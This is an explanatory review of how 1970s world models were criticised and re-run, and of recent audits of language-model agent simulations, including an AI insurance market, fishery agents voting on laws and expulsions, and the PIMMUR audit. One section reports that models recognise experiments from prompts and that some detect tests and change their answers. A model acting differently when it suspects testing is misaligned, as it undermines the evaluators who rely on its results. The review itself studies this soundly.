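The simulated market has 300 firms in 11 industries, four AI vendors, four private insurers and an insurer of last resort. The simulation covers 300 days in 100 rounds. In each round, a firm sees up to three vendors, learns what its neighbours have done and what has gone wrong lately, and decides whether to adopt AI, renew a contract, buy insurance or pull out. One model, Qwen3-8B, makes the decisions and negotiates the prices.

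The accidents come from a separate exercise, in which a real AI agent carried out 68,058 office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, in an isolated workspace. A checking program scored the failures, and a formula assigned them monetary values.

Yuan and colleagues ran the market with and without insurance, using the same firms and accidents, from three random starting points. On average, 84.38 per cent of firms were using AI at the end with insurance and 74.97 per cent without it. Bankruptcies averaged 1.33 with insurance and 4.33 without it, a difference of three firms out of 300. Insurance mostly made adoption faster. The gap in adoption averaged between 26 and 30 percentage points over the whole period in each of the three pairs of runs, but had narrowed to about 9 by the last day.

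Part of that gap was written into the rules. The model gives each firm a score for its readiness to adopt AI, and the firm adopts only if the score clears a threshold. The formula for the threshold lowers it slightly whenever an insurance market exists, even for a firm that has no policy. Without insurance, the formula also gives neighbours' adoption a fifth less weight as evidence that AI works, and this discount shrinks as insurance spreads. Nobody can say how much of the gap these two terms produce, because Yuan and colleagues tried 14 variations on other settings, such as the price of insurance and the severity of losses, but didn't vary these. Insurance raised adoption in all 14, by 4 to 13 points.

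Their most revealing check replaced the language model with hand-written rules for every decision, in a market where insurance was on offer. Adoption was 75.84 per cent and bankruptcies 4.67, close to the figures for language-model firms with no insurance. Only 41 per cent of the rule-based firms bought insurance, compared with 82 per cent of the language-model firms that were offered it. The promised benefit therefore depends heavily on whether real firms would buy insurance as readily as the firms run by Qwen3-8B did, which the simulation can't show.

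Yuan and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and list what they left out. In the simulation, insured firms never become careless, because the accidents are the same in both markets. Insurers pay valid claims at once, before the program checks who is bankrupt. One faulty model never causes accidents at hundreds of firms on the same day, which is an obvious worry for anyone insuring AI.

### Agents that write their own laws

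The administrator in Emergence World has to translate each law from English into a change in the town. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) considers this translation brittle because it can lose or distort proposals the designer didn't foresee. His agents instead write their laws as short computer programs that run every round.

Rehm, who works at Meta, built on GovSim, an earlier simulation in which agents share a fishery. Five agents fish a lake for up to 12 rounds, and each needs seven tons a round to survive. The fish left after the catch double in number, up to the lake's capacity:

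$$\text{next stock} = \min\big(\text{capacity},\ 2 \times (\text{stock} - \text{catch})\big)$$

A full lake of 100 tons can yield 50 tons a round indefinitely, well above the 35 tons the five agents need. In the harshest version, the lake's capacity shrinks to 56 tons, which yields 28 tons a round and feeds only four of them. After each catch, the agents talk, draft laws, preview the effects of each valid law, and vote. A law can cap catches, transfer savings or expel a member.

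When fish were plentiful, no one starved in any of the 12 rounds in 21 of 40 runs where the agents could not make laws, and in 30 of 40 where they could. The gain is only suggestive, since it is not statistically significant after Rehm corrects for six comparisons. When the lake couldn't feed everybody, law-making prevented starvation in one run in 40.

Rehm tried three changes to this harshest version, and two of them each raised the success rate to 11 runs in 40. One let the models reason at length before acting, which worked because they passed laws to expel members. The other gave the community a treasury of 100 tons at the start, which worked because the models shared it out, and all five members survived in ten of those 11 runs. The two changes scored the same because Rehm's measure counts starvation but not expulsion, so a group that expels a member can still count as intact. The third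 change let a single agent enact laws without a vote. Every expulsion that agent considered went through, but only 6 runs in 40 succeeded.

In the runs without these changes, agents often proposed to expel someone, but the proposals usually failed at the vote. Agents passed only 1.6 per cent of the laws whose preview named the victim. To find out why, Rehm took one law from an earlier run and put edited versions of it to eight models. When the expulsion took effect at once and the preview named the victim, 8 per cent of the votes were yes. When the expulsion was delayed until a future crisis, so that the preview showed nobody leaving, 55 per cent were yes. Two thirds of these yes voters mentioned the removal in their explanations, so most had understood the law.

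Rehm concludes that the form of the choice matters more than the agents' ethics. That goes a little too far, because a law that delays expulsion until a crisis is also milder, not only presented differently. When he added a line naming the future victim, support fell to 33 per cent, so presentation accounts for only about half of the difference.

The wording of the prompt had an even larger effect. With the lake at its worst, agents voted for their own removal 34 per cent of the time. A short note about duty to the community raised that to 91 per cent, and a note about self-interest cut it to 2.5 per cent. These results come from one lake, five agents and a single test law, but they should worry anybody who plans to let AI agents approve rules, since whoever writes the ballot or the prompt may have more say over the outcome than the voters do.

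### What a reader can inspect

Yuan and colleagues print their formulas in roughly the detail that World3's builders did in 1974, and Akkil and colleagues published their prompts. But neither group can write down how its agents will behave. World3 represents the effect of pollution on length of life as a curve, and a critic who thinks the curve is too steep can draw another. Emergence World has no such curve for what an agent does when its energy is at 5 per cent and its neighbour has three credits. That behaviour depends on the model's weights, and a critic can learn it only by running the simulation.

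That also makes it harder to find out which assumptions matter. A critic can vary World3's causal links one at a time, whereas a designer of agents can swap the whole model, which changes every assumption at once, or reword the prompt. There is no complete list of prompt sentences to test for their effect on a result, such as a vote that moves from 2.5 per cent to 91.

World3 will produce the same curves on any computer, but Akkil and colleagues warn that rerunning their towns exactly depends on vendors keeping the old models available. Yuan and colleagues avoided this problem by using a model that anyone can download, recording its exact version and setting its randomness to zero. They also saved the prompt and answer for each of 262,563 decisions, so a critic can look up what any firm did on any day and the reason it gave. But the same model generated that reason, which may not describe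 what produced the decision.

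## What happened when critics took the world models apart

Anyone who doubted a curve in World2 or World3 could replace it and run the model again, which is a cleaner test than rewording an agent's prompt. Forrester invited people to try this, and hoped that those with a better model would present it "in the same explicit detail" as his own. He had printed World2's equations in 1971, so the first critics worked on that model. World3's technical volume came out more than two and a half years after *The Limits to Growth*, and Hecox (1976), in *Limits to Growth Revisited*, had still found no public explanation for the delay. The team gave drafts to a few groups of critics, but everyone else had only graphs to argue about.

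### Technology as a sixth stock

World2 calculates the resources that the world uses in a year as

$$\text{resource use} = P \times n \times m$$

where *P* is the population, *n* is a fixed amount per person and *m* is a multiplier that rises with the material standard of living. Pollution has an equation of the same form. The Cultural Evolution Society's *World Dynamics*, a teaching module that prints the model's code, remarks that World2 has no technological progress. People at a given standard of living need as much ore in 2070 as they did in 1970.

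Robert Boyd, who later became known for his work on cultural evolution, added the missing part, technology, as a sixth stock in a short 1972 note in *Science*. As technology accumulates, it cuts resource use and pollution and raises food output. He also had births fall as people grew richer. The altered model didn't collapse, and its population settled at a high standard of living.

Boyd had put a technological optimist's assumptions into World2 and got an optimistic future, much as Forrester's assumptions had produced a pessimistic one. The rerun doesn't show that the optimist is right. But Forrester had said that World2 was the model he should use for recommending action, and changing a single assumption that informed people dispute reverses the action the model supports. In *Nature* that August, Oerlemans, Tellings and de Vries reported a different change. They let the simulated society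 respond to worsening conditions, and concluded in their title that this "may give hope for the future".

William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, examined World2 relation by relation in *World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data* (1973). He objected that Forrester had estimated none of the model's relationships from data, and he thought some of them were wrong. World2 had no technical progress and no way for producers to replace a scarce resource with more capital or labour. Nordhaus also argued that its population equations contradicted the record of rich countries, where birth rates have fallen. When he replaced these assumptions with his own and reran the model, the decline disappeared. He concluded that World2's behaviour was highly sensitive to its details, which Forrester had denied.

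The chemist Ugo Bardi, who wrote a book about the controversy, counts 27 pages in Nordhaus's paper and 21 in Forrester's reply. Forrester and two colleagues answered the criticism about population well. The curve that Nordhaus criticised describes how births respond to living standards if nothing else changes. He had compared it with real countries, where food, crowding and health change at the same time. Their answer doesn't resolve his criticism about technical progress.

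Nordhaus still blamed the population equations in *World Modelling from the Bottom Up* (Nordhaus, 1975), calling the neglect of falling population growth in developing economies the essential reason for the pessimism of both Forrester and the Meadows team. This is hard to accept, because World3 does make couples want fewer children as industry grows, and it still collapses. The Cultural Evolution Society's module also includes a run of World2 with the normal birth rate halved, from 4 to 2 per cent a year. People live much better for a while, then pollution soars and the crash comes anyway. The omission of technology seems to explain far more of the pessimism than the neglect of falling population growth.

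### Steps and rates

Researchers at the University of Sussex's Science Policy Research Unit could examine World3, the newer model, because they had access to drafts of its documentation. Their book appeared in 1973 as *Thinking about the Future* in Britain and *Models of Doom* elsewhere. It was the unit's first book, according to *Critical approaches to innovation and alternative policy models for innovation* (2025). Different specialists examined different sectors of the model. Marstrand and Sinclair, who examined pollution, objected to treating all pollutants as one substance with one behaviour. They argued that pollution is mostly local and that people who live with it demand a remedy, whereas World3 directed attention to "an imaginary race against time between Life and Global asphyxiation".

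In the Sussex book *Models of doom*, Cole and his colleague Curnow reran the model, replacing the one-off improvements in *The Limits to Growth* with gains that continue every year in resource discovery, recycling and pollution control. These changes postponed the collapse indefinitely. The science writer Brian Hayes, who worked through World3's 150 equations for his *American Scientist* article *Computation and the Human Predicament*, considers *Models of doom* the most carefully argued of the rebuttals.

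Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker, of the research organisation Resources for the Future, also testified to the US Congress in 1973 that the MIT team had slanted its case. They said the pressures on the planet compound in every run, while the technologies that would counter them improve only in one-off steps, if at all.

We can test this with the simple economy used earlier to explain the overshoot. Its capital stock grows by 2.8 per cent a year at first, and extraction begins to tie up more of that capital once half the resource stock is used up. In this test, the resources needed for each unit of output fall by a constant percentage every year.

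| Resource use per unit of output | Half the stock gone | Usable output peaks | Output at the peak (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Year 53 | Year 53 | 4.5 |
| Cut once, to a quarter, at the start | Year 96 | Year 96 | 15 |
| Falls 1% a year | Year 65 | Year 66 | 6.3 |
| Falls 2% a year | Year 86 | Year 94 | 12 |
| Falls 3% a year | Year 140 | About year 240 | About 100 |
| Falls 4% a year | Never | Never | No peak |

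A yearly improvement of 1 per cent achieves less than the single step that Kneese and Ridker complained about. An improvement of 2 per cent achieves about as much, since resource use per unit of output then takes 70 years to fall to a quarter. The outcome changes in kind only when improvement outpaces growth. Above 2.8 per cent a year, total resource use falls even as the economy expands, and above about 3.6 per cent the economy never uses up the first half of its stock. The objection is therefore right that compounding improvement can prevent the collapse, but this depends on how fast improvement is relative to growth, and critics and builders could both choose the rates they liked. This toy model also leaves out pollution, food and population, any of which could end growth first.

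*Models of Doom* included a reply from the MIT team, "A Response to Sussex". The team listed five main areas of disagreement and accused the critics of applying "micro reasoning to macro problems". It also complained that the Sussex group had offered no model of its own for how growth and resources interact, and had not specified which inventions or social changes would keep growth going.

Much of this is fair. "Technology improves by so much a year" is as much an assumption as "technology doesn't improve", and in a rerun like the one above, the improvement requires no capital and arrives without delay. In the 4 per cent row, a unit of output needs less than a fiftieth of its original resources after a century, which is easy to imagine for a telephone but hard for a loaf of bread. Several critics also assumed that people would adapt once conditions became intolerable. Hecox points out that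 they never justified ignoring the lag between when a problem starts and when society recognises it, and that lag produces the overshoot in World3.

The reply is weaker on the central issue. The builders had said that collapse followed under every assumption they had tried except deliberate limits on growth, but they hadn't tried steady technological improvement. They partly conceded the point in 1992, when they revised World3 for *Beyond the Limits* and included runs in which technologies improve by a few per cent a year, after a delay and at a cost in capital. With enough of these improvements combined, the simulated world gets through the twenty-first century without a collapse, though the cost lowers living standards.

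### Ten per cent

In papers published in 1976 and 1977, Vermeulen and de Jongh kept World3's structure and tested its parameter values. They found that changing three industrial capital constants by 10 per cent from 1975 onward was enough to avert the model's population collapse.

The earlier formula for capital growth shows why such small changes matter. In the simple economy, new investment adds 9.5 per cent to the capital stock each year and wear removes 6.7 per cent, so growth is a small difference between two large numbers. If people invest a tenth less, capital wears out a tenth sooner and each unit of output needs a tenth more capital, then investment adds 7.8 per cent and wear removes 7.4 per cent. Growth falls from 2.8 to 0.4 per cent a year, and the first half of the resource stock lasts more than a century instead of 53 years.

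No one in 1975 knew any of these constants for the whole world to within 10 per cent. *Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) infers that the builders had to tune the sensitive parameters to get their published results. The sensitivity alone doesn't establish that, since the builders might have picked reasonable values and got those results by chance. The sensitivity also partly supports the builders, because in the simple economy the 10 per cent changes that prevent an early decline are the ones that slow growth, which is what the team recommended.

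Varying all of World3's inputs at random within their margins of error gives its population curve a standard deviation of about 43 per cent. This makes the curve useless for forecasting numbers, but the general trends of the variables stay predictable.

Donella Meadows was franker about the model's weaknesses than most of her defenders. In *Groping in the Dark* (1982), a review of the first decade of global modelling that she wrote with John Richardson and Gerhart Bruckmann, she expressed great confidence in the model's qualitative conclusions and mixed confidence in its numbers, some of which she called pure guesses. She also listed the structural assumptions that worried her most, including that the capital needed per unit of yearly output (*v*) is constant, so capital never has diminishing returns, that investment in industry is whatever remains after other claims on output, and that labour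 contributes almost nothing to production.

Her doubt about *v* has large consequences. If each additional factory yields less than the last, *v* rises as capital accumulates. In the simple economy, growth stops once *v* rises from 3 to about 4.3, even if the mines are still rich. Capital then levels off and crashes much later or not at all, because a stationary economy uses up its resources more slowly. Economists would add that technical progress, Boyd's sixth stock, normally offsets diminishing returns.

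### Models built to disagree

*World Models Resources and Environment* (1979) says the Limits model encouraged other groups to build their own, "if only to prove that Meadows et al. were wrong". A rerun changes the values of the builders' variables but keeps the variables themselves. Another team may think those were the wrong variables, and it can test that by building a rival model.

The most determined effort to build a rival model came from the Fundación Bariloche in Argentina. Latin American researchers who had discussed the MIT work at a meeting in Rio de Janeiro thought it reflected the worries of rich countries. In their view, the catastrophe that World3 projected for the future was already happening to the poor majority of humanity. In *¿Catastrofe o nueva sociedad?*, Herrera, Scolnick and colleagues described a model they had developed between 1972 and 1975 to calculate how quickly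 the world could meet everyone's basic needs.

Nordhaus examined a preliminary version after a meeting in Austria in October 1974 and described how the team built that goal into the mathematics. Basic needs meant more than 3,000 calories a day per person, twelve years of schooling for at least 98 per cent of children, and a house of about fifty square metres for each family. Each year the program divided labour and capital among five sectors to maximise life expectancy. Once a region had met its needs, the program also took into account the share of national income going to other consumption. The model divided the world into four blocs: the developed countries, Latin America, Africa and Asia. It had no limits on minerals, energy or pollution, because the team had studied all three and decided that they raised costs without stopping growth.

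With no aid between the blocs, the developed countries and Latin America reached the targets. Africa and Asia improved at first, but population growth of about 2.5 per cent a year used up their land, and living standards fell again. In a second run, the developed countries gave 2 per cent of their national income to Africa and Asia, which then developed much as Latin America had. The team noted that this was half of what rich countries were spending on the arms race.

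Nordhaus found the project's moral starting point convincing and its ethics more explicit than those of earlier models. He was much more critical of the details. The program maximised each year's life expectancy without considering later years, and a planner who does that with a fixed stock of resources will consume everything at once. The model avoided this only because the team had confined investment to between 21 and 25 per cent of national income until needs were met, a rule for which he could see no serious economic or ethical reason. He also objected to life expectancy as the sole target, since maximising it alone may produce a long but miserable life.

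His most damaging finding was that the case for aid depended on assuming no technical progress. The team had made that assumption as a cautious worst case. When critics at the meeting objected, the team ran the model again with productivity growing as it had in the United States from 1889 to 1953. All four blocs then met basic needs within a short time, even without aid. Adding technical progress had also removed the collapses in Boyd's and Nordhaus's tests. Although the Argentine team disagreed with MIT about nearly everything, its preliminary conclusion depended on the same assumption as MIT's.

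Each group's values had determined which disasters its model could show. World3 has one undivided population, so it can't show a poor majority alongside a rich minority. The Bariloche model can show that, but it can't show copper running out. Donella Meadows and her co-authors observed in 1982 that both teams called their work normative, but the MIT team meant that it had identified an outcome to avoid, while the Bariloche team meant that it had described a society to aim for. Fitting either model to historical data would not have exposed these choices, because they concern which quantities the modeller counts.

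Other teams drew their models' boundaries differently. For the Club of Rome's second report in 1974, Mihajlo Mesarovic and Eduard Pestel, the professor who had secured the Volkswagen grant, divided the world into ten regions. They expected regional disasters at different times rather than a single global collapse. The demographer Nathan Keyfitz, in *Understanding World Models*, surveyed results ranging from mass starvation in the twenty-first century to prosperity for two or three times the population of his day. He looked for the dominant variable in each model, the one that largely determines the result. This is a sensible way to read such models because a policymaker can then debate one assumption instead of all of them.

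### When the model adds nothing

Bill Keepin found a case where the models barely calculated anything, a possibility that all these critics had not considered. In 1981 he went to the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research centre near Vienna, to examine the models behind *Energy in a Finite World*, the institute's study of global energy over the next fifty years. The study had taken seven years, 225 person-years of work and about $6.5 million. Its reports described three computer models, for energy demand, energy supply and economic effects, connected in a loop that passed results from one model to the next until the results were consistent.

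Keepin (1983), in *A Critical Appraisal of the IIASA Energy Scenarios*, compared the loop's inputs with its outputs without examining the steps between them. He used a hand calculator to work out the oil supply of a region made up of Western Europe, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, South Africa and Israel. The analysts had given the model three grades of domestic oil, at about $12, $20 and $26 a barrel, and limits on how much oil the region could extract or import in each five-year period. Keepin used the cheapest grade at the maximum permitted rate until it ran out, then moved to the next, and set imports at their permitted maximum. His curves fell almost exactly on the published ones. For coal and gas, he plotted the analysts' limits without doing any arithmetic, and they matched the results.

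This happened because the supply model is a linear program, a method that finds the cheapest mix of sources that satisfies demand within stated limits. Such a program tends to use the cheapest source up to its limit and then add the next cheapest. If the limits are tight, the answer is largely a list of those limits, which the analysts had set by judgment.

The method also exaggerates small differences in cost. Fast breeder reactors, which make more nuclear fuel than they use, had a large share of the projected electricity supply. Keepin traced this to a 2 per cent cost advantage that the inputs gave them starting 25 years in the future. Nobody can estimate a reactor's costs that closely so far ahead. Yet the study's leaders had called their conclusions robust, and one of those conclusions implied building a nuclear plant every few days for fifty years. Early tests inside the project had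 shown how sensitive the results were to small cost changes, but the final reports didn't cite them. Keepin judged the supply projections to be "opinion, rather than credible scientific analysis".

His journal version, *A technical appraisal of the IIASA energy scenarios* (Keepin, 1984), appeared in *Policy Sciences* with an article by Brian Wynne, a sociologist of science. Wynne examined how the institute had come to present informal judgment as formal calculation. Members of the energy programme replied that Keepin had examined only one part of a broad study. Keepin had already acknowledged this and had praised the programme's data gathering. He had also taken the demand figures as given, so his result applies to supply, but the programme had publicised its supply scenarios more than any other part of the study. Schrattenholzer was still discussing the effects of the two articles in *The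 IIASA scenarios of 1981 compared with the IEW results of 1992* (1992).

The small economy in the table above is a hand-calculator version of World3, and it also reproduces the main result. World3's builders supplied rules about investment, wear and extraction costs, not a curve of industrial decline. The decline follows from how those rules interact, which most people couldn't have worked out unaided. The IIASA model, by contrast, took predetermined oil curves as inputs. The simulated insurance market described earlier lies somewhere between the two, because its firms make their own decisions but its adoption formula already favours a world with insurance.

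### Which criticisms hit the conclusion

The reruns that added technological progress did the most harm to *The Limits to Growth*. Its team had found that only deliberate limits on growth prevented collapse, but Boyd, Nordhaus and the Sussex group each found a defensible assumption that also prevented it. The Bariloche model showed that a team with different aims wouldn't have asked the same question. These criticisms don't refute the narrower claim that an economy will overshoot if its demands compound faster than its remedies and people notice the trouble late. Kneese and Ridker, who had accused the team of slanting its case, told Congress that carbon dioxide emissions might set relatively firm long-term limits.

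Other criticisms mainly change the date of the modelled decline. Doubling the resource stock does this, and so do Vermeulen and de Jongh's 10 per cent adjustments within the model's horizon, if they work by slowing growth. Diminishing returns to capital would probably have a similar effect. The date still matters to a government, because a decline due in 2015 calls for very different policies from one due in 2150.

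Many objections would apply to any model of the world, since every such model lumps unlike things together, guesses where data are missing and reflects somebody's view of what matters. In 1975 Nordhaus proposed giving each uncertain parameter a probability distribution and calculating the spread of results, so that "pessimistic" or "conservative" would have a definite meaning. He conceded that with hundreds or thousands of parameters the calculation would cost too much, and that the big models were "simply too big to evaluate". Computing has since become cheap enough to do it for World3, but someone still has to choose whether to maximise life expectancy or income.

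The modellers had the tools to avoid the remaining faults. The MIT team could have released its equations along with its book, and the IIASA team could have compared its outputs with its inputs before announcing robust conclusions.

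## What happens when language-model simulations are audited and re-run

Keepin found the IIASA oil curves among the model's inputs. Simulations built from language-model agents can have the same fault, and researchers can introduce it without noticing because the inputs are ordinary sentences. In 2024 Liu, Chen and colleagues simulated the spread of fake news and reported patterns that matched observations of real people. Their prompt had told every agent that humans often show confirmation bias, a preference for information that fits what they already believe, and that the agent "should demonstrate a similar tendency". When another group deleted this instruction and ran the simulation again, the share of agents that ended up believing the fake news fell from 56 to 33 per cent.

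The second group did this as part of an audit, *The PIMMUR Principles* (2026). They searched four databases for simulations published between December 2022 and May 2026 that used groups of language-model agents to study social behaviour. Three language models screened the 2,575 records, and their decisions matched human reviewers' on 97 of a sample of 100. The screening left 576 studies from 350 papers.

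### Six criteria

PIMMUR stands for the audit's six criteria. For each one, the auditors wrote a rule for judging whether a study passes or fails, based on the study's details.

| Criterion | What counts as a pass | Studies that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have at least one assigned characteristic, such as an age, values, a personality or a job | 85.4% |
| Interaction | What one agent does affects another | 92.6% |
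| Memory | Agents act more than once and retain something between rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | Fewer than three of six language models judge that the prompt steers agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Fewer than three of six language models can identify the experiment from its prompt | 37.7% |
| Realism | The researchers compare the results with data on real people | 36.1% |

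The first three criteria are easy to meet. A job title is enough for an agent to satisfy Profile, however the agent then behaves. Only 14 studies, or 2.4 per cent, met all six criteria, and 91.1 per cent clearly failed at least one. The rest had published too little to judge. The auditors left missing details out of the pass rates, and they think the rates are too generous because they suspect that unreported details often hide failures.

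Different kinds of study fail different criteria. No study of bargaining games passed Unawareness, because researchers have run such games for decades and the models' training text describes them. In the group of open-ended societies, which includes Smallville, seven of the eight studies that could be judged passed Unawareness, but none compared its results with data on people.

The figure for steering is the least certain, and the auditors rate their confidence in this finding as moderate. On average, the six models flagged 50.6 per cent of the prompts as constraining the outcome, but GPT-5.6 approved only 28 per cent of them and Gemini 3.7 approved 73 per cent. On a sample of 33 simulations, the models' agreement with human judges averaged 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models also tended to count a personality description as steering, which the human judges did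 not.

### Agents that recognise the experiment

To test recognition, the auditors gave each model a study's prompt and asked which social phenomenon the researcher was investigating. The models answered correctly in 65.2 per cent of cases.

Psychologists usually hide the purpose of an experiment from subjects, because people who guess it may behave as they think the experimenter wants. In a 1959 study by Martin Orne, the expected effect appeared only among subjects who could state the hypothesis. *LLM-based Human Simulations Have Not Yet Been Reliable* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) raises the same concern about language models, some of which can detect that they are being tested and change their answers.

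In an earlier pilot on 39 papers, models of the GPT-4o generation recognised the experiment 50.8 per cent of the time. The auditors conclude that more capable models make worse subjects. This is plausible, but the pilot used different studies as well as different models, so the change of sample may explain part of the rise. The test also measures whether a model can identify an experiment when asked, and a model that can name the Prisoner's Dilemma may not use that knowledge while it plays.

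As one remedy, the auditors suggest using models trained only on old text, such as Talkie-13B, whose training material stops around 1930. Such a model can't recognise an experiment that psychologists devised later. But its training text doesn't cover delivery drones or chatbots either, so it would be little use for testing rules about AI.

### Five re-runs

The auditors re-ran five published simulations. They picked studies that had released their code, had failed on steering or recognition, and had claimed a resemblance to human behaviour, so the five can't be used to estimate what share of the 576 would fail.

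The clearest evidence that recognition changes behaviour comes from a simulation of social balance. The psychologist Fritz Heider theorised that groups of three tend to settle into stable patterns, such as two friends with a common enemy. Cisneros-Velarde (2024) told each agent who liked whom and asked whether its new opinion of another agent would be positive or negative. In the re-run, some agents given this prompt cited Heider's theory in their reasoning. The auditors then gave the agents personalities, let them infer the relationships from conversation, and asked for opinions in their own words. Balanced groups fell from 60.7 to 34.4 per cent of 640 runs, and agents often stayed friends with two others who disliked each other.

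When the auditors tested the changes separately, hiding the theory lowered the balanced share by 26 percentage points and adding personalities lowered it by 14. Conversation alone made almost no difference. Their version also used a program to score the tone of each opinion. The program may score a polite description as friendship, which could account for some of the drop.

In a simulated game of telephone, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told 15 agents to pass a message along a chain "as accurately as possible". The meaning drifted faster when the instruction omitted that phrase. The auditors add that chains without the phrase were no different from chains told to be as inaccurate as possible, but their statistical test only failed to detect a difference (P = 0.079), which does not show that there is none.

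Cho and colleagues (2025) studied herd behaviour by telling an agent how its peers had answered a multiple-choice question. When the agent had to learn its peers' views through conversation instead, it changed its answer less often, and in some settings the effect disappeared.

The auditors reproduced the fifth result. De Marzo and colleagues (2023) had agents join a network one at a time and choose friends after seeing how many friends each member already had. A few members became extremely popular, as happens in real networks. The auditors hid the counts and had each newcomer chat with every member before choosing friends, and the same pattern emerged. They used 300 agents instead of 2,500 because the number of conversations rises with the square of the population, and a smaller network is a weaker test of this pattern.

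The auditors say that reported effects often "vanish or reverse", but in their own figures belief in fake news and social balance each shrank by only about two fifths. When they reworded the prompts, the fake-news gap persisted, though it narrowed from 23 points to 16. They ran older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, so the results don't show how current models would behave. Nobody checked whether 56 or 33 per cent is closer to what people would believe, so the re-run shows only that the result depended on an instruction the researchers had written.

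All six criteria concern claims about people, so they apply to stand-in use. The auditors exempt studies of what a particular collection of machines does. A direct-use study such as Emergence World doesn't need human-like profiles or data on humans. The worries behind Minimal control and Unawareness still matter, though, because its prompts encouraged conflict and a model that recognises a test may behave differently in actual use.

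### The average persona

A simulation can pass Profile and still have residents who all behave alike. Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, defend these simulations but give an example of the problem. In one game, two players each ask for between 11 and 20 points and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one point less than the other receives 20 extra points. People's choices vary widely, with a median of 17, while language models almost always choose 19 or 20.

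Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, call this the "average persona". They trace it to training, which rewards a model for predicting likely text and so favours common views over rare ones. They reviewed 21 prominent simulations from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen included some real-world comparison, and all of these checked whether the average matched. Only nine checked how much the agents varied, and seven of those found that the agents varied less than people do. None claimed to match human variation.

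Group behaviour can depend on the exceptions, so an accurate average isn't enough. The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied this in 1978 with models in which people act once enough others have. Suppose 100 residents of the drone town are deciding whether to sign a petition. One will sign unprompted, another needs one earlier signature, another needs two, and so on up to 99. Each signature prompts the next until all 100 have signed. If every resident instead needs the average number of earlier signatures, about 50, nobody signs because nobody will go first.

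Adding agents doesn't restore the variety. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, gave eight models 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and had them complete a personality questionnaire that 2,058 people had also answered. They measured coverage as the share of people who had at least one simulated persona in a small neighbourhood around their answers. Coverage ranged from 6 to 80 per cent, and increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 barely raised it. The models that followed their personas most faithfully also exaggerated them. The gap between personas described as high and low in a trait was more than six standard deviations. Psychologists call a gap of two "huge".

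The personas in that test were random combinations of attributes, so they differed from the human sample by design. But one model's responses also clustered when it played profiles of the actual respondents. Clustering also depends on the task, since the model with the most uniform personalities gave the widest range of answers to moral questions.

*Distribution-First Population Simulation* (2026) compares two ways of using the same model to predict how a population would divide between several options. When the researchers asked the model directly, it described a spread. When they had 25 separate agents choose, the agents clustered on one option in 85 per cent of the tests, usually the one that looked most rational. The paper compares the agents' choices with the model's own estimate, which may itself be wrong about people.

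If a simulation has low variation but the right average, Wu and colleagues would still accept claims about the general shape of collective behaviour, though not about exact proportions or what particular agents do. If the average is also wrong, they consider the simulation unsuitable for learning about people.

### Surroundings that shape behaviour

Even with varied agents, conversation alone can't represent many policies, so Li and Tao want simulations to include an explicit model of the agents' environment. In their scheme, a visibility rule determines what each agent sees at each step, and a schedule determines who may act. Other rules then determine the consequences of those agents' actions and update the environment. They want outsiders to be able to inspect and change each of these parts separately.

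Many simulations announce a policy, such as the council's noise fee, in every agent's prompt on the first day, so the whole population knows about it at once. In a real town, some people would read the notice, others would hear about it from a neighbour, and many would learn of it from their first bill. Without a rule for which agents learn of the policy and when, a simulation can't show whether better publicity would change the result.

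*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence for this. It simulates a social network of 100 agents with fixed views on whether advanced AI should be regulated. Doubling the number of recommended posts from five to ten raised the share of interactions between agents on the same side from 54.2 to 56.8 per cent. Starting with a slightly more clustered network had a larger effect, raising the share from 46.2 to 54.2 per cent, so that same-side interactions became the majority. Who saw whom therefore mattered in this network, but changing the schedule of how often agents were active, which Li and Tao also emphasise, made no significant difference.

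Some modellers worry that explicit rules leave the agents only narrating outcomes the rules have already fixed, as the adoption formula in the insurance market partly did. Li and Tao reply that removing the rules only moves the assumptions into prompts and turn order, where they are harder to find. The insurance case also supports their reply, since anyone can read the formula and change it.

### Sensitivity tests for prompts

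World3's critics could make the collapse disappear by changing a constant by 10 per cent. Changes to a prompt can't be measured in percentages, and one that looks trivial to a person can greatly change the result. Ye and colleagues had agents play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. Every agent had the same persona, a strategic player who wants to maximise its payoff, and only the layout varied. With GPT-5.2, agents cooperated 76 percentage points less often when the persona was written as a bulleted list than when it was written as a paragraph.

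The table lists five tests that a simulation of this kind should face, with a published result for each.

| Test | In the drone town | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the prompt but keep its meaning | Describe the nurse in a list instead of a paragraph | Ye and colleagues: cooperation changed by 76 points |
| Change the model | Run the town on another company's model | Ye and colleagues: the same rewording changed cooperation by 77 points in Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1 in DeepSeek-V3.2 |
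| Hide the hypothesis | Ask residents about their week instead of the drones | *The PIMMUR Principles*: balanced groups fell by 26 points |
| Repeat with new random draws | Run the same town thirty times | *The PIMMUR Principles*: believers in fake news averaged 56 per cent, plus or minus 32 |
| Remove an available action | Take away the petition | Rehm: somewhat fewer fishery runs avoided starvation without law-making |

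The last two results are imperfect examples. The fake-news runs used six different stories, so the variation between them isn't all chance. Rehm removed law-making to study its effect, not to check whether another finding was robust, and the difference was only suggestive. But removing an option and re-running the simulation is a valuable test, because agents can only do what the designer's menu allows. In Emergence World, it would mean running the towns again without a tool for punching.

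A result that changes under one of these tests isn't always a failure. Ye and colleagues separate changes that shouldn't matter, such as layout, from changes to the society itself, such as who knows whom. A result that depends on layout is an artifact of the software, while one that depends on the network may hold only for towns with that sort of network. They also want more testing for more ambitious claims, from modest checks for generating ideas to the strictest for policy advice. This partly answers the objection that full audits cost too much.

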